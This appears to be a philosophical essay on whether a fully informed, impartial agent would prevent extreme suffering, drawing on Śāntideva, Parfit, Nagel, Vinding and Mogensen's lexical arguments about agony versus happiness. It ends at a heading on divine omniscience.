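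The argument depends on the premise that pains are real but persons are not. Thinkers of the older abhidharma tradition held this view, since they took momentary experiences to be among the basic constituents of the world. But Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing exists independently, including pains. Priest and colleagues point out that if we may disregard persons because they exist only by convention, we may disregard suffering for the same reason. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, suggests that Śāntideva borrowed the premise from his opponents to persuade them. A fully informed agent believes only what is true, so the strong claim needs the premise to be true, whether or not some opponents accept it.

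### One self or none

The verses about ownerless suffering are probably not by the poem's original author. The oldest known version lacks them, and scholars think a later editor added them. The older verses compare the world to a single body and encourage the reader to identify with others, which erases the boundary between selves by extending the self to everyone. The added verses erase it in the opposite way, by encouraging the reader to give up the idea of a self.

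Arthur Schopenhauer argued that the boundary between selves is not ultimately real. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he claimed that only compassion gives an action moral worth, and he looked for a metaphysical explanation of compassion. He accepted Kant's view that space and time belong to how we experience things, not to things as they are in themselves. He reasoned that things can be many only by being in different places or times, so reality in itself is not many. In his view, a compassionate man recognises his own inner nature in the other person, while a cruel one sees an absolute gulf between himself and his victim.

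Schopenhauer didn't think anyone could learn this insight from his books. He held that abstract knowledge makes nobody good, and that kind people have the insight without being able to state it. So the insight resembles experiential understanding more than a belief. He also thought that at its clearest it leads beyond compassion to resignation, in which a person gives up willing altogether. Someone who had stopped wanting anything might not make even a small sacrifice for the million.

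Open individualism, a present-day relative of Schopenhauer's view, is the claim that all sentient beings are essentially versions of you. In *A convergence of moral motivations*, Vinding says he often feels that he is selfishly trying to save future versions of himself from torture, though hardly any will share his name. He compares ordinary egoism to caring about one's own suffering only on Tuesdays.

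C. I. Lewis's adviser had the same selfish reason to help, but only by stipulation, whereas an open individualist thinks that all of us really have it. A fully informed agent would know whether this view is true, and could get a motive from it only if it were. Even then, the agent might not help, since people can know that they will suffer from something and still not prevent it. Many smokers, for example, keep smoking even though they know that they will be the ones living with the damage to their lungs in thirty years.

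Parfit reached the other conclusion. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that a person's identity over time consists only in more particular facts, such as bodily continuity and links of memory and character. In one of his cases, surgeons transplant each half of my brain into a different body. Two people wake up, and both remember my life. They can't both be me, since they are two people, but my relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is the connections, which can be weaker or stronger, rather than identity itself.

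### Caring less instead of more

Parfit wrote that accepting this view made him less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others. Only the greater concern for others helps the million, and it is hard to see why caring less about oneself must lead to it. Sidgwick had already raised this difficulty when he asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care about another part any more than about some other series.

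Parfit thought it defensible to say either that we have no reason for special concern about our own futures or that the connections between the stages of a life are enough to justify that concern. On the second view, an egoist can accept everything Parfit says about identity and still care about their own future much as before.

The Buddhist version of this dispute began in the 1990s with Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism. Williams argued that to put himself ahead of someone else, he needs only to tell the two of them apart, and ordinary distinctions are enough for that. He concluded that to rule out selfishness, Śāntideva's argument would have to abolish even the everyday person, which would leave nobody to follow the bodhisattva path and nobody to rescue. In *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* (2002), Wetlesen replies that Williams assumes an individualistic idea of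 the everyday person. If my everyday self can include other people, keeping it need not make me selfish. Harris sees little sign of such a self in verses that describe suffering as having no owner.

Harris thinks Williams is uncharitable, since most of the poem addresses ordinary persons, but he finds that Śāntideva still faces a dilemma. If Śāntideva says that everyday persons matter enough to give us a reason to prevent future pain, then my tie to my own future self gives me a reason to put that self first. If he says instead that such persons are mere fictions, it is unclear why anyone should care about the future at all, even their own. Śāntideva's answer, that everyone agrees suffering should end, doesn't help much, since people may agree only because they believe in lasting selves.

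Mark Siderits tries to avoid the problem by removing persons from the argument. He says that either pain is bad impersonally or no pain is bad, and that the second option is absurd. On his account, the idea of a person is useful for reducing pain. Each stream of experiences is well placed to prevent its own gum disease, so it makes sense for each to brush its own teeth and call its later stages "me". When favouring oneself would lead to more pain overall, the idea no longer serves its purpose and we should set it aside.

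Harris says common opinion holds both that we should relieve suffering when this isn't too demanding and that we may give our own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses the unreality of selves to undermine the second principle, but Harris objects that it may undermine the first as well. He imagines a world where suffering exists only in isolated flashes, connected to no other mental events, and says he has no intuition about whether anyone should prevent it. Other people may have one, particularly if the flashes are of the worst agony, but they might be imagining somebody there to feel it.

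The test choice requires only the first of Harris's two principles, since the sacrifice is small. The bodhisattva's metaphysics would matter only if the sacrifice were large or the agent cared about nobody but himself.

The second agent gives its own future a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0. On learning that selves are fictions, it decides that the two weights must be equal. If it raises the weight on others to 1, it saves the million. If it lowers the weight on its own future to 0, it doesn't care about the million, but it also has no use for its savings, which only its future self could spend. It then has no reason either to pay or to refuse, so the slightest sympathy or spite would decide what it does. But if the sacrifice were immediate, such as a minute of hard work, an agent that cared only about the present moment would have a reason to refuse.

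Priest and colleagues defend special concern for one's own future on causal grounds: I have a hangover today because of what my past self drank, and I am not linked to other people in that way. But one person's actions also affect other people. A factory owner who poisons a river makes strangers ill downstream, and this seems to give him more reason to care about them. In the test choice, the agent's decision settles whether the million suffer, so if causal influence is what matters, the agent is connected to all of them. The egoist has to explain why only special kinds of link, such as memory, count.

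Susan Wolf raised a more general doubt about Parfit, denying that his account of what persons are has any consequences for how we should treat them. Learning what a person consists of may not change our reasons for caring about people, just as learning that a table is mostly empty space gives nobody a reason to stop putting plates on it. In *Altruism in the charnel ground*, Harris (2018) thinks Wolf's objection probably succeeds against Parfit, but that Śāntideva can say more, because his poem also argues that ordinary life is impermanent and unsatisfying. Someone who accepted that would have less reason to cling to his own projects. But he might also see less point in rescuing people so that they can go on with ordinary life, although rescuing the million would still spare them years of agony.

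### One person among others

The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator rGyal tshab read Śāntideva's argument as relying much less on the unreality of selves. On his reading, suffering is bad wherever it occurs, and anyone who favours himself must explain what makes him special. Priest and colleagues object that this begs the question, because anyone who grants that suffering is bad no matter whose it is has already granted the conclusion.

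Thomas Nagel tries to argue for that starting point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), while keeping the ordinary belief that people are separate. He thinks that my pain still matters when I step back and see myself as just one person among others. In his example, I am in a burn ward and need morphine, and the patient next to me hopes that we will both get some. Nagel asks us to imagine being baffled by this hope. The other patient has a reason to want morphine for himself, but why would he want it for me, unless my groaning bothers him? Nagel expects us to find this bafflement very strange.

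Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone, and agent-relative if it is a reason only for particular people, such as a mother's reason to watch her son's school play. Nagel claims that severe pain gives everyone an agent-neutral reason to relieve it. He says that the awfulness of his pain is a reason for him to have morphine, and that this reason doesn't depend on the pain being his. He adds that someone who had lost all idea of himself as distinct from others would still see at once that his pain was bad.

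In *Hedonic Value*, Stuart Rachels agrees with Nagel's conclusion but finds these arguments inadequate. "Awful" might mean awful for whoever has the pain. The person with no idea of himself would then know that something dreadful was happening without knowing whom it was dreadful for.

An egoist can accept the objective standpoint on similar terms. Following Sidgwick, Rachels distinguishes two egoists. One thinks his happiness is more important from the point of view of the universe, and we can fairly ask him why it should matter more. The other claims only that his happiness is good for him, and grants that yours is good for you. When this second egoist looks at the world as Nagel recommends, he sees billions of people, himself included, each with a reason to end their own pain, but he finds no reason to help the others.

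Rachels argues against him from his own experience. My best evidence that pain is bad comes from being in pain. The experience itself seems bad to me then, and the fact that it is mine plays no part in that judgement. So my reason to end the pain is that something bad would stop. It would stop just as completely if somebody else ended it, so other people have the same reason to end it.

The argument is weakest where it infers what gives me a reason from what I notice. Someone who hears a fire alarm thinks about getting out, not about which building he is in. Yet an identical alarm in another city gives him no reason to leave. His location matters, and he doesn't think about it because it was never in doubt. An egoist can likewise say that people in agony don't ask whose agony it is because they already know, and that its being theirs is still part of their reason to end it.

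The argument still weakens the egoist's position somewhat, because he can no longer say that he experiences his pain as bad only for him. He has to add the "only for him" himself. This gives some support to the reason claim but little to the strong claim, because an agent could agree with Rachels that it had a reason to save the million and still decide that it had a better reason to keep its money.

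### Calling indifference irrational

Some writers go further and call indifference to other beings' agony irrational. Jonathan Leighton, who campaigns for the prevention of intense suffering, argues in *Pragmatically reframing ethics* that our belief in separate, continuing selves is essential in daily life but hides a deeper truth that Buddhists and Parfit recognised. From this perspective, he says, extreme suffering is intolerable in itself, not just for the being who undergoes it, and overlooking it and letting it continue can be seen as irrational.

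Leighton prefers to avoid words like "ought", so his argument relies heavily on "intolerable". Agony is intolerable to its victim in the sense that he can't bear it. Other people evidently can bear his agony, and Leighton himself complains that policymakers tolerate what they would never agree to undergo. Calling agony intolerable in itself must mean either that nobody should tolerate it, which is the conclusion he needed to prove, or that nobody who saw clearly could tolerate it. The second claim is a prediction about motives, and it is open to the doubts about whether a fall in self-concern must produce concern for others.

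Pearce relies on science rather than Buddhism. In a passage that Vinding quotes, he says that unless modern science is badly mistaken, he isn't special and neither is anybody else. He concludes that if agony is bad for him, it is "objectively bad for anyone, anywhere". But an egoist who claims only that his own happiness is good for him also agrees that he isn't special.

Vinding's argument from consistency is meant to work even if persons are fundamentally distinct. I know from experience that intense suffering is bad and worth avoiding for me, so I should conclude that it is bad and worth avoiding for everyone. In his book, he compares the egoist to a man who says that two plus two equals four for him but not for you.

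A careful egoist says that each person has reason to avoid his own suffering, and he applies this rule to everyone. His position is as consistent as the rule that all parents should feed their own children. In the later essay, Vinding acknowledges that people may point to relevant differences between their own suffering and others', but leaves that debate aside.

To show that the egoist is mistaken, Vinding has to show that "mine" isn't a relevant difference. Rachels asks why, if the separateness of persons justified a man in refusing to make sacrifices that don't benefit him, the separateness of the sexes wouldn't justify him in refusing to make sacrifices that don't benefit men. Most people think that sex is plainly irrelevant here. The egoist will reply that everyone, including people who hate sexism, treats their own toothache differently from a stranger's. That may only show how common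 the bias is, but it does mean that the comparison won't persuade people who don't already suspect that favoring themselves is a bias.

Vinding's stronger case concerns time. When John is in agony and reaches for a painkiller, the pill can't help John as he is at that moment (John1). It can only help a slightly later John, whom Vinding calls John2. John1 can't feel John2's pain any more than he can feel a stranger's. Vinding asks why, if John1 has reason to help John2, he doesn't also have reason to help everyone else whose experiences lie outside his present moment. He also considers a brain whose halves surgeons have disconnected, so that it contains two subjects. It would be odd if the left half suddenly had less reason to spare the right half pain. If it doesn't, why should two brains in different skulls have less reason to help each other?

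Memory and expectation seem to mark a difference, since John2 will remember being John1. Vinding answers that we don't think strangers would deserve more concern if they happened to share our memories. This is less clear than he suggests, because many people would feel special concern for an exact copy of themselves who remembered their childhood, as Parfit's second answer would lead us to expect.

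Parfit also compared "I" with "now". Someone who ignored tomorrow's agony because it wasn't happening now would seem to give too much weight to the present, and perhaps an egoist gives too much weight to himself in the same way. Rachels thinks the analogy needs more work before it can persuade anyone. It can also narrow an egoist's concern. If he decides that consistency requires him to treat persons and times alike, he can become impartial about both, or he can care only about himself now, which would be very imprudent but equally consistent.

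### The bodhisattva's delusion

John Pettit, replying to Williams, says selfishness stems from a false belief in a vulnerable inner self. He thinks a person who stops clinging to that self also stops being selfish. Harris grants that this may remove the greatest obstacle to compassion. But an agent without that obstacle may also lack a motive to help. Harris says a perfectly calm being could rationally adopt either complete altruism or total apathy.

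Some Buddhists believe that compassion is our innate nature and appears by itself once clinging stops. If they are right about human beings, that would support the tendency claim. Harris doubts that Madhyamaka thinkers can hold that compassion is innate, since they deny that people have any fixed nature.

He suspects that the famous verses were never meant as a proof. They appear among meditation exercises, and a person who has already decided to help everyone can use them when her resolve weakens. If she becomes too attached to herself, she reflects that selves are unreal, and if she becomes apathetic, she thinks of how ordinary beings suffer. On this reading, the bodhisattva saves the million because she committed herself to removing all suffering before she began to meditate, and insight into the self only helps her keep that commitment.

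An exchange in Śāntideva's ninth chapter, on wisdom, is awkward for anyone who hopes that perfect knowledge would be enough. An objector asks who has the task of helping if there are no beings. Śāntideva agrees that the effort "is due to delusion", but says that one keeps the delusion about one's task in order to relieve suffering. If he means this literally, the bodhisattva helps partly because she keeps a delusion that a fully informed agent would not have.

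A more charitable interpretation is that she uses the word "beings" as astronomers use "sunrise", without taking it literally. A fully informed agent could do the same and think of the million as a million beings who need its help. But it could equally consider one more being, the one with the savings, and ask what helping them will cost him.

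## A choice between futures that mix happiness and agony

In the test choice the agent gives up very little, but the Priority premise has to hold whatever the price. To test it, suppose an agent has full information, opposes suffering for its own sake and favours nobody. It has to bring about one of two futures:

- Future A contains ten billion good lives and no agony.
- Future B contains a hundred billion excellent lives, and a million other beings in agony for years.

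The agent has no money at stake and gains nothing either way. If it chooses A, it gives up other people's happiness, which an impartial agent may also care about.

### Three calculations from the same facts

Suppose a good life is worth 1 unit, an excellent life 2, and the life of each of the million −1,000, which makes it as bad as a thousand good lives are good. These invented numbers illustrate how the verdict changes when the facts stay the same.

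A symmetric utilitarian adds up the happiness and subtracts the suffering, unit for unit. A is worth 10 billion. B contains 200 billion units of happiness and 1 billion of suffering, so it is worth 199 billion, and the symmetric utilitarian chooses B.

Other people think suffering matters more than equally intense happiness, so they multiply suffering by a fixed weight. If the weight is 100, B is worth 200 − 100 = 100 billion and is still better. If the weight is 1,000, B is worth 200 − 1,000 = −800 billion, and A is better. The two futures are equally good when the weight is 190.

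On a lexical view, no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering. The name comes from dictionaries, where "azure" comes before "baby" because second letters matter only when the first letters are the same. Someone who holds a lexical view likewise compares the extreme suffering in two futures first, and considers happiness only to break a tie.

| Value theory | Future A | Future B | Better future |
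|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric utilitarianism | 10 billion | 199 billion | B |
| Suffering weighted by 100 | 10 billion | 100 billion | B |
| Suffering weighted by 1,000 | 10 billion | −800 billion | A |
| Lexical view | nobody in agony | a million in agony | A |

A heavy weight and a lexical view give different answers once B is big enough. With a trillion excellent lives in B, its happiness would be worth 2,000 billion, and even someone who used a weight of 1,000 would choose B. On the lexical view, A would still be better, even if only one being in B were in agony. So only the lexical view supports the Priority premise in every case.

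Knowing exactly what agony and a good life are like doesn't obviously tell the agent whether −1,000 is the right value for an agonised life, even if there is a true exchange rate between the two. Someone can know how coffee tastes and how a string quartet sounds without knowing how many cups the quartet is worth. The value affects the choice, because a symmetric utilitarian who put each agonised life at −200,000 would choose A without giving suffering any special weight.

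### Siding with the people in agony

Vinding's *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* starts from the ordinary idea that a pleasure is worth some suffering if the person who has both thinks so. This idea gives no answer when one person in agony judges that no happiness could make up for it, and another in bliss judges that the bliss would make up for any agony. Vinding proposes that we side with whoever is worst off, giving total priority to preventing moments of suffering that the sufferer considers impossible to outweigh, even if the sufferer thinks so only briefly.

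He calls such suffering "black", and calls intense suffering "red" when the sufferer doesn't judge it this way. If a being can't make the judgement, he counts its suffering as black when it is about as intense as black suffering in those who can. He accepts that a split second of black suffering is worse than red suffering of any length. He adds that in real life prolonged red suffering would almost certainly turn black, so nobody should rely on the distinction.

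The objection Vinding finds strongest at first sight is that keeping the person you love most alive might be worth one instance of the worst suffering. He answers that this sounds acceptable only because we imagine a stranger suffering. An impartial judge should reach the same answer if the loved person is the one who suffers, and in that case Vinding thinks a painless death would be better. This is a good challenge to anyone who chooses B while picturing the million as strangers. But some people would disagree with him, and would urge a badly burned husband or daughter to go through terrible treatment and live.

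*The Compensation Question*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, retells an example by Jamie Mayerfeld in which no lives are at stake. We could spend our resources on anaesthetics for surgery patients, or on a drug that gives happy people extra pleasure as intense as the pain the anaesthetics would prevent. Most people would choose the anaesthetics, whereas a symmetric utilitarian would be indifferent. *The Compensation Question* then asks whether we would rather please a thousand serene Buddhist monks than anaesthetise a smaller group of patients.

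The example is persuasive, but it supports giving suffering a weight greater than 1, not necessarily a lexical view. Someone who would choose the anaesthetic for ten patients over pleasure for a thousand monks gives suffering a weight of at least 100, and with the numbers above she could still choose B. If she would choose it for five patients, she gives suffering a weight of at least 200 and should choose A. She holds something like the lexical view only if she would choose it for one patient against *any* number of monks.

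There is also a reason to count B's happiness for less. According to *The Compensation Question*, many people think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable but not wrong to refrain from having a happy one. On this view, choosing A does not wrong the people who would then never exist. Suppose the ten billion people in A would also live in B, with excellent lives instead of good ones, and the other ninety billion excellent lives count for nothing. B's happiness is then worth only 20 billion, so any weight above 10 makes A better.

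In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, Leighton calls his position "xNU+", where "NU" stands for negative utilitarianism and "x" marks a special concern for extreme suffering. He argues that suffering contains an urgent need for change, while a contented person has no such need for bliss. He also denies that many mild pains can add up to one agony. Climbing many small hills, he says, never causes the altitude sickness that comes from one long climb in the Himalayas. He thinks it is unreasonable to create bliss for some people if it means extreme suffering for others, so he would presumably choose A.

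The argument from urgency seems to me to show less than that. Nobody urgently needs the excellent lives in B, but many things are worth having even if nobody would suffer without them. Leighton's "+" also allows for exceptions. It stands for people's strong intuitions, such as the wish to thrive and not to harm anyone directly. He says a workable way of making decisions must respect these intuitions even if more extreme suffering results.

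The arguments so far are moral, and a fully informed agent might reject them. Vinding also argues from information: people avoid thinking about extreme suffering because it is unpleasant, and then wishfully assume that it can't be that bad. If that is why B seems attractive, an agent that couldn't avoid thinking about the suffering would choose A. Vinding is probably right that most people underestimate agony, and an agent that learned what it was like might raise the weight it gives agony from 10 to 1,000. But no finite increase would give agony lexical priority, so the agent would choose B again if B were large enough.

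### Bliss, and the risk of agony

The same agent can't ignore the excellent lives either. It knows what a hundred billion people feel when they fall in love, hold a newborn child or finish the work of a lifetime. People who have never been very happy may underestimate bliss, just as comfortable people underestimate agony.

Vinding accepts that there could be a moment of bliss so great that the person having it thinks it could outweigh the worst suffering. He says one can reasonably doubt that such moments occur, but that there is no doubt that the corresponding moments of agony do. An agent with full information would know whether such moments of bliss occur. If B turned out to contain billions of them, Vinding would still side with the victims, because his principle is a rule for choosing which of two conflicting judgements to act on, not for deciding which is mistaken.

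Others would say that bliss is valuable but can't make up for agony. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering* describes the philosopher Clark Wolf's view that pleasure is good in itself, but that pleasures and pains don't cancel out as utilitarians usually suppose. If Wolf is right, the subtraction in the table makes no sense, however accurate the figures are.

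A defender of B can point to the risks people take. Anyone who drives to a party accepts a small chance of burning in a wrecked car, and most people don't think this is foolish. If you had to live in one of the two futures, with an equal chance of being anyone in it, A would guarantee you a good life, while B would give you about a 1 in 100,000 chance of agony and otherwise an excellent life. Many people would probably choose B.

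The million in B did not agree to take any risk. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, distinguishes risking only oneself from exposing others to risk. An old hermit with no family who goes for a dangerous swim does nothing very objectionable, but risking another person's life to make a fortune is much worse. Like Harsanyi's equal chances, the gamble requires ignorance that a fully informed agent doesn't have. The agent would have to say that the million *would* have accepted the risk if they hadn't known who they were, and this may not console them.

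Still, small risks cause a serious problem for lexical views. In *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, an online discussion, a participant asks whether anyone would really prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 1 in 10^100 chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. On a strict lexical view that extends to risks, any chance of extreme suffering is worse than any amount of ordinary pain. A lexical agent could avoid this by ignoring very small risks, but if it ignored every risk just below one in a million, it could take a million of them and have roughly a 63% chance of causing agony at least once. A fully informed agent that knew the future for certain wouldn't have this problem, but any agent with ordinary foresight would.

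### What evolution taught us to fear

Another argument for B is that evolution may have exaggerated our horror of pain. A predator can end all of an animal's chances of reproducing in a few seconds, but no single meal or mating could gain the animal as much. Natural selection would have made us fear injury more than we love any pleasure, whether or not agony is worse than bliss is good.

This argument has two versions. The first is that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. If so, our worst agony now outweighs our best bliss, but the people in B might have pleasures that match it, perhaps because they have redesigned their brains. The second is that evolution gave us a misleading moral conviction that agony matters more than equally intense bliss. A fully informed agent would know where this conviction came from and might trust it less.

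The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* asks why anyone should accept a moral symmetry. Even if the best pleasure and the worst pain were equally intense, it wouldn't follow that one could make up for the other. This is correct, and it is enough to answer the version of the objection about intensity. It doesn't answer the version about convictions, because someone who distrusts the conviction that agony matters more needs another reason to reject the symmetry.

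But evolution could equally have made us overrate being alive. Leighton uses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's term "existence bias" for our readiness to do almost anything to go on living. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* describes a small pilot study in which Metzinger signalled students on their phones at random times and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72% of the time. Metzinger doesn't treat this as significant evidence, and a student may decline to relive a dull bus ride even if they didn't think it was bad. But if we should discount our horror of agony because evolution explains it, we should also discount our enthusiasm for a hundred billion lives, so the argument does little to help us choose between A and B.

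### During the agony and afterwards

In 1973 a gas explosion killed Dax Cowart's father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin when he was 25. Vinding recounts that Cowart repeatedly asked to die, while doctors treated him against his will for ten months. The treatment was about as agonising as the fire, and he tried several times to kill himself. He later won a lawsuit against the oil company, earned a law degree, married and considered his life a happy one. He still wished he had died instead of being treated, and said no happiness could compensate for what he had been through.

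Cowart's judgement was the same during the agony and afterwards, which makes his case unusually strong evidence for Vinding's view. Another man might go through the same treatment, beg to die, and twenty years later be glad that the doctors ignored him. Vinding's principle gives priority to the judgement he made in the burn ward, while a defender of B will give priority to the later one, made after he had seen how the rest of his life turned out.

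Each of them has a weakness as a judge. The older man has to rely on memory, and the volunteers in the cold-water experiment misremembered pain within minutes. The younger man feels the pain, but he may be unable to think about anything else. People under torture have betrayed friends whom they knew the torturers would hurt next. We don't conclude that ending one person's agony is worth causing two other people's, so a person's willingness to do anything to end his agony doesn't prove that he would be right to do it. The younger man therefore deserves a great deal of trust about how bad the agony is, but less about how it compares with everything else.

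Vinding could reply that he defers to sufferers only about whether happiness can outweigh their suffering, and that when one victim's agony conflicts with another's, his principle is to minimise the number of such moments. This restriction is sensible, but he needs a reason to trust the sufferer about happiness and not about other people's pain, given that the sufferer can attend to neither.

A fully informed agent knows what both men think and why. If it understood an experience only while feeling it, it might waver like the alternating Caligula, choosing A while feeling one victim's agony and B while feeling the joy of one of the hundred billion. If it judged from memory instead, it would need a principle for combining the two judgements, which more memories wouldn't provide.

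### One tortured life

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives the best formal argument for a lexical view, though he doesn't endorse the view. He derives it from premises that many people find plausible, to see which of them we would have to give up to avoid it. He considers whole lives, and begins with three assumptions about comparing populations. The first is that any two populations are comparable. The second is that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The third, called separability, is that adding the same group of people to two populations never changes which is better.

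He adds two premises about value:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of "lousy" lives, which are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lousy lives along with them makes the result worse than if we had added nobody.

The argument then has two stages. The first shows that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, so is a single tortured life. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say a thousand. By separability, two tortured lives would be at least as good as one tortured life and a thousand lousy ones, which would be at least as good as two thousand lousy ones. Repeating this step would make ten billion tortured lives at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the premise about torture.

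The second stage starts with any number of good lives. Adding them along with enough lousy lives would be worse than adding nobody. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives, so adding the good lives with one tortured life would also be worse than adding nobody.

If the million in B have tortured lives in this sense, an empty world would be better than B. And if ten billion good lives are better than an empty world, A is better than B.

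The drawback is that if even one future life will be bad enough, it would apparently be better for nobody to exist again. Mogensen mentions two ways to soften this. We could define a tortured life as one so terrible that perhaps nobody will ever live it. We could also say that the argument is only about which outcomes are better, and that people may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on that. With the second reply, an agent could agree that A is better than B, or that an empty world is better than B, and still not be obliged to act on it.

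Someone who rejects the premise about lousy lives can say that some lives are good enough to justify any number of lousy ones. In one lexical theory that Mogensen discusses, each life gets one score for what is deep and important and another for more trivial things, and the trivial totals matter only when the important totals are tied. This theory could favour B. If excellent lives score 2 on what is important, good lives 1 and tortured lives −1,000, the important scores add up to 199 billion for B and 10 billion for A, as they did for the symmetric utilitarian. A lexical view favours A only if it gives preventing agony priority over every kind of happiness, including the best.

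### From torture to a headache in small steps

The premise about torture faces a well-known objection, the sequence argument, which is usually about the length and intensity of pains. Suppose pain comes in a hundred levels, from torture at 100 down to a mild headache at 1. Ten years at level 99 seems worse than one year at level 100, since the pain is hardly any milder and lasts ten times as long. A hundred years at level 98 seems worse again. After 99 such steps, we reach a headache that lasts 10^99 years. If each step makes things worse, this headache is worse than a year of torture.

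If enough happiness can outweigh any number of headaches, it can outweigh torture too. Anyone who holds the lexical view has to reject some step in this argument.

One way is to deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step, as Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have done. Mogensen says he can't take this seriously. An agent that accepted it might judge a year of torture worse than the long headache, even though a chain of pains leads from the torture to the headache and each pain is worse than the one before. If all the pains were available at once, the agent would have no obvious way to choose among them.

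Another way is to reject one of the steps, on the grounds that pain at some point becomes unbearable and no length of bearable pain is as bad. This sounds arbitrary if we picture touching a hot object and the pain becoming infinitely worse when the object warms by a tenth of a degree. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, answers that the threshold can be in the experience rather than the temperature, since "I can't bear this" may mark a real change. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* adds that a small step can cross a threshold of this kind. For example, the faintest discomfort is only slightly worse than feeling neutral, yet worse than any length of time spent feeling neutral.

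The comparison with neutral experiences shows that such thresholds exist, but that one exists simply because a neutral moment has no badness, so a million of them have none either. A pain just below the unbearable is already dreadful, and a thousand years of it would be more dreadful. The defender still has to explain why no amount of it could be as bad as a second of slightly worse pain.

The defender could also avoid a sudden break. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* suggests that enough stubbed toes could be worse than one method of torture, but not worse than three methods used at once on the same victim. It also suggests that the total badness of mild suffering levels off as more is added. If one lousy life has a badness of 1, the next adds a half, the next a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds 2, but a few tortured lives can exceed that.

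Levelling off conflicts with separability, because how much badness a lousy life adds would depend on how many other lousy lives there are. It would matter less that someone on Earth had a lousy life if billions of people on a distant planet had lousy lives too. Mogensen's first stage shows why the conflict is unavoidable. Given his three assumptions, if several tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, then a single tortured life is too. The suggestion about three methods of torture avoids this problem because it is about what happens within a single life.

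Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, tries many-valued logic instead, in which a claim can be partly true. Perhaps "ten years at the next level down is worse" is nearly but not completely true at each step, and the small shortfalls add up over 99 steps. He finds that whether sequence arguments work in a common logic of this kind depends on how one formulates them.

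So anyone who holds a lexical view has to reject something that looks obvious, though the sequence argument doesn't refute such views. Full information doesn't help much in choosing what to reject, because an agent could know exactly how each of the hundred pains feels and still be unsure whether ten years at level 57 is worse than one year at level 58.

### An agent that won't violate anyone's rights

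An agent can fail to satisfy the Priority premise without caring much about happiness. Suppose B is about to happen, and the agent can replace it with A only by torturing one innocent person for an hour. The agent knows what the million people in B will go through, opposes it, and cares no more about the one person than about anyone else. But it believes that nobody may torture an innocent person, even to prevent more torture, so it refuses, and the million suffer for years.

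Philosophers call this belief an agent-centred restriction because it limits what each agent may do. It doesn't change which outcomes are best, so an agent with such a restriction can still agree that A is far better than B. Some people think restrictions give way when enough is at stake, and a million victims may well be enough. But an agent with an absolute restriction would refuse even with a billion victims at stake, without being ignorant of anything.

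Restrictions may also explain some of the intuitions that seem to support A. Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* describes a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens accept the arrangement, but a few leave forever. Mogensen points out that leaving does nothing for the child. It makes more sense as a refusal to be part of a wrong. Readers can sympathise with that refusal without believing that no happiness can outweigh such misery, or taking any other view about how much happiness is worth how much suffering.

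He also changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, but rescuing her would require destroying that happiness. In this version, he no longer finds it obvious that the city's happiness fails to justify letting her suffering continue. Mayerfeld, considering an older version of the example by William James, says his own intuition survives when nobody is using the victim for the others' benefit. Their disagreement matters for A and B because it isn't clear whether the million are used or simply unlucky. B resembles Omelas if the hundred billion live excellent lives because the million suffer, but it resembles Mogensen's changed story if the two groups merely exist in the same future.

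Knutsson argues that exposing people to a risk of great harm without their consent is especially wrong when it is done for what he calls a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, we may drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, although this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but we may not do so just to make someone's pleasure more intense. If the excellent lives in B are a pure benefit, his argument gives an agent a reason not to create B, even if the agent thinks B would be the better future.

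So respect for rights can lead the same agent to refuse to create B and also to refuse to do what is necessary to stop it. The agent violates no one's rights in either case, but it spares the million only when it refuses to create B.

### The price of avoiding agony

Even the lexical agent can't always avoid extreme suffering. If every available future contains some, it will choose one with a thousand beings in agony over one with a million, and the thousand will suffer because of its choice. In that case, "avoids extreme suffering" can mean at most that the agent allows no more of it than it has to.

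Agents that allow trade-offs also avoid extreme suffering, but they would give up only a limited amount of happiness to do so. With the numbers above, the symmetric utilitarian would give up at most a thousand good lives' worth of happiness to spare one being from years of agony. Someone who gives suffering 100 times as much weight would give up at most a hundred thousand. All of these agents would prefer a third future, with B's hundred billion excellent lives and nobody in agony, to B itself. They avoid agony in the weaker sense that they never accept any they could prevent without giving up something else they value.

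Opposition and Impartiality support this weaker claim, at least for agents without restrictions that stand in the way. An agent that is against everyone's suffering needs some reason to let it happen, and here it has none. How strong that reason must be depends on the agent's theory of value. In the test choice, the symmetric utilitarian would give up as much as a billion good lives' worth of happiness to spare the million, so it would make the small sacrifice. But given a choice between A and B, it would let a million beings suffer for years.

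## An omniscient God who permits suffering

Many people believe that a real agent has chosen a world with agony in it. Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally describe God as omniscient, omnipotent and perfectly good, and philosophers have argued for centuries about how such a being would act. Their arguments bear on the strong claim even if there is no God, because the claim covers every possible agent.

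### Deriving goodness from knowledge

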